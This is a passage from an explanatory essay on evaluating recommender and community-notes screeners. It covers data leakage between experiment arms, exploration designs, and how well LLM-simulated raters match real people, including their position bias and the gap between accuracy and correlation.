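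Brennan and colleagues also found signs of the leak on a real recommender system with millions of users. The platform promoted recently published content in some countries and changed nothing in the others. Among the untreated countries, engagement with recent content was higher where people's interests overlapped more with those in the treated countries. They acknowledge that this before-and-after comparison is not rigorous proof, but shared training data would produce this pattern.

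The experiment by Su and colleagues supports the same remedy, since separately trained models showed a growing benefit from exploration. *PIE* (2023) describes a more elaborate version on Facebook's video service. The researchers trained two models of the same design, only one of them on exploration data, and randomly deleted some of that model's other data so that both training sets were the same size. They also varied whether users saw exploratory videos, at about 6% of impressions. With all four combinations, an operator can measure how much exploration data improves the model separately from how much exploratory videos worsen users' experience.

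For notes, dividing the posts keeps the two sets of ratings apart, but the same people still rate both. If the notes screener A selects lead raters to expect official links, they will apply that expectation to B's notes too. Dividing the raters as well would prevent this, if each group had enough people from both sides to calculate a bridging score.

### Testing simulated raters against real ones

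A screener's simulated raters can be right about the average but wrong about individuals. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four AI models and ranked them. GPT-4o then simulated each participant, using their demographic details and their own account of their values. Its overall scores for the four models correlated almost perfectly with the human ones (0.98 to 0.99), although four points are not many for a correlation.

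GPT-4o's predictions for individuals were much weaker. It picked a participant's favourite 40% of the time when it read that person's real conversations and 32% of the time when it held its own conversations first, compared with 25% for guessing. Kirk and colleagues also measured how consistent people were by comparing each participant's ranking with the same person's numerical ratings. The favourites matched only 69% of the time, so a screener should be judged against a ceiling of this kind rather than against 100%.

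Presentation order also distorted GPT-4o's rankings in the simulated conversations. It ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last 7% of the time, while people showed only a slight preference for the last. An operator who asks a language model to compare drafts should therefore shuffle the list repeatedly or have the model score each draft alone. GPT-4o is now an old model, and Kirk and colleagues used only a written profile, whereas the Supernotes network learned from millions of ratings.

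Newer models have not solved the problem for fact-checks. *No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' quality scores with human ones on 2,000 notes from the Chinese platform Weibo. The correlations for four recent language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1, were between 0.21 and 0.25. All four scored the notes too low, and GPT-6 Astra underrated their supporting evidence by 1.7 points on a five-point scale. Smaller models trained for the task had a lower average error but ranked the notes no better. If the Weibo notes were all of similar quality, range restriction would account for part of the weak correlations.

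A simulator can have a low average error without being able to tell people apart. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which covers 19 preregistered studies of simulated survey participants, therefore measures accuracy and correlation separately. It defines accuracy as one minus the ratio of the average error to the scale's range. If equal numbers of people answer 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale, a simulator that answers 4 for everybody is 89% accurate by this measure, even though its answers don't distinguish between people.

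A bridging screener must predict approval accurately for each of the two sides. If it predicts 60% approval from each side when the real figures are 90% and 30%, it gets the average right but wrongly judges that the framing has majority support on both sides. The operator should therefore compare predicted and actual approval separately for each side, using the audit sample because it includes the rejected framings.
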